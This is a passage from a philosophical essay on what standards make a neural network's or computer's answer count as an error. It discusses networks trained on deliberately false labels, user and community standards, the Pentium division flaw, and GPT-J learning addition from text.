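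Doshi and colleagues call the false labels "corrupted" and say that network B "corrects" them. These terms are natural because they made the labels false on purpose to see whether the networks would learn addition anyway. But if a spy agency had trained the same networks on the same data, with those 1,630 labels serving as entries in a codebook, network A would be a success and network B a failure. The two cases would differ only in the intentions behind them, since the training process and the final weights would be identical.

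The functions a network gets from selection therefore don't depend on the observer. They are facts about its history, much as the specification is a fact about the Pentium's history. But when the labels are false, these functions can include producing false sums. Calling 61 a mistake then requires a different standard, which in this experiment came from the researchers.

### Users and communities

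Users can apply standards that come from neither the designer nor the training. One of Feser's readers, a computer scientist, pointed out that no practical computer adds in the full sense, because its storage is limited. A circuit that adds 32-bit numbers, for instance, gives 0 for 4,294,967,295 + 1. That answer is correct for a programmer who wants arithmetic modulo 2³², but wrong for a bank adding up deposits. Similarly, the network that adds modulo 113 answers 37 to 100 + 50, which is correct for someone who wants remainders but not for someone who wants ordinary sums.

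If users set the standard, we need to know which users count. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018), Buechner considers letting a computer's user stipulate which function it computes, but leaves open who may do this and what that person would have to know. Without some restriction, a new owner could turn every error into a correct answer by stipulating a different function, without changing the machine. Such a standard is good for judging whether to use a network, but it gives no reason to think that the network was making mistakes before the new owner chose the function.

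A community's standard is more stable than one person's. Agreement with a community is also central to the solution Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein. *Asymmetric Communication* applies a related idea to language models and concludes that only the people who receive a model's outputs enforce correctness, and that they also bear the responsibility for relying on those outputs. The model isn't answerable to the standard, because it makes no commitments that others could challenge or hold it to.

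The paper holds that greater ability would make no difference to whether a system has commitments. Some models can predict their own behavior or report on their internal states with limited reliability, but a report is not a commitment. Commitment requires a position in a practice whose members hold one another to account, and no test of ability can show that a system has such a position. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give one to artificial systems.

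This is plausible as an account of who is responsible for a wrong answer. It is less convincing if it means that an answer is wrong only when somebody treats it as wrong. Intel sold the Pentium for more than a year before Nicely noticed the flaw, and the chip's owners had presumably accepted some bad quotients in that time. Those quotients were already wrong before Nicely checked them. A defender can reply that the shared practice of division had already settled the right answers. But then the standard comes from the practice, and what a particular recipient accepts matters only as evidence.

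A shared practice is most important for models that learn from human language. GPT-J learned the plus sign from text by people who used it for addition, so we can know what the sign stands for without a researcher's label. GPT-J's training is a less reliable guide to the sign's meaning, because the model learned to predict whatever came next in the text. If a document gave 68 + 57 as 115, training rewarded the model for predicting 115 there. As in the experiment with false sums, the model could do what training rewarded and still give an answer that is wrong under the shared practice.

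Whether the practice supplies a standard *for* GPT-J, or only one by which people judge it, depends on how the practice affected the model. If people only compare its answers with true sums afterward, they are only judging it. Their judgments become part of a model's history if developers use them to retrain it or to choose which version to keep. On the selection account, the surviving model would then be for giving true sums, at least on the kinds of questions that people checked.
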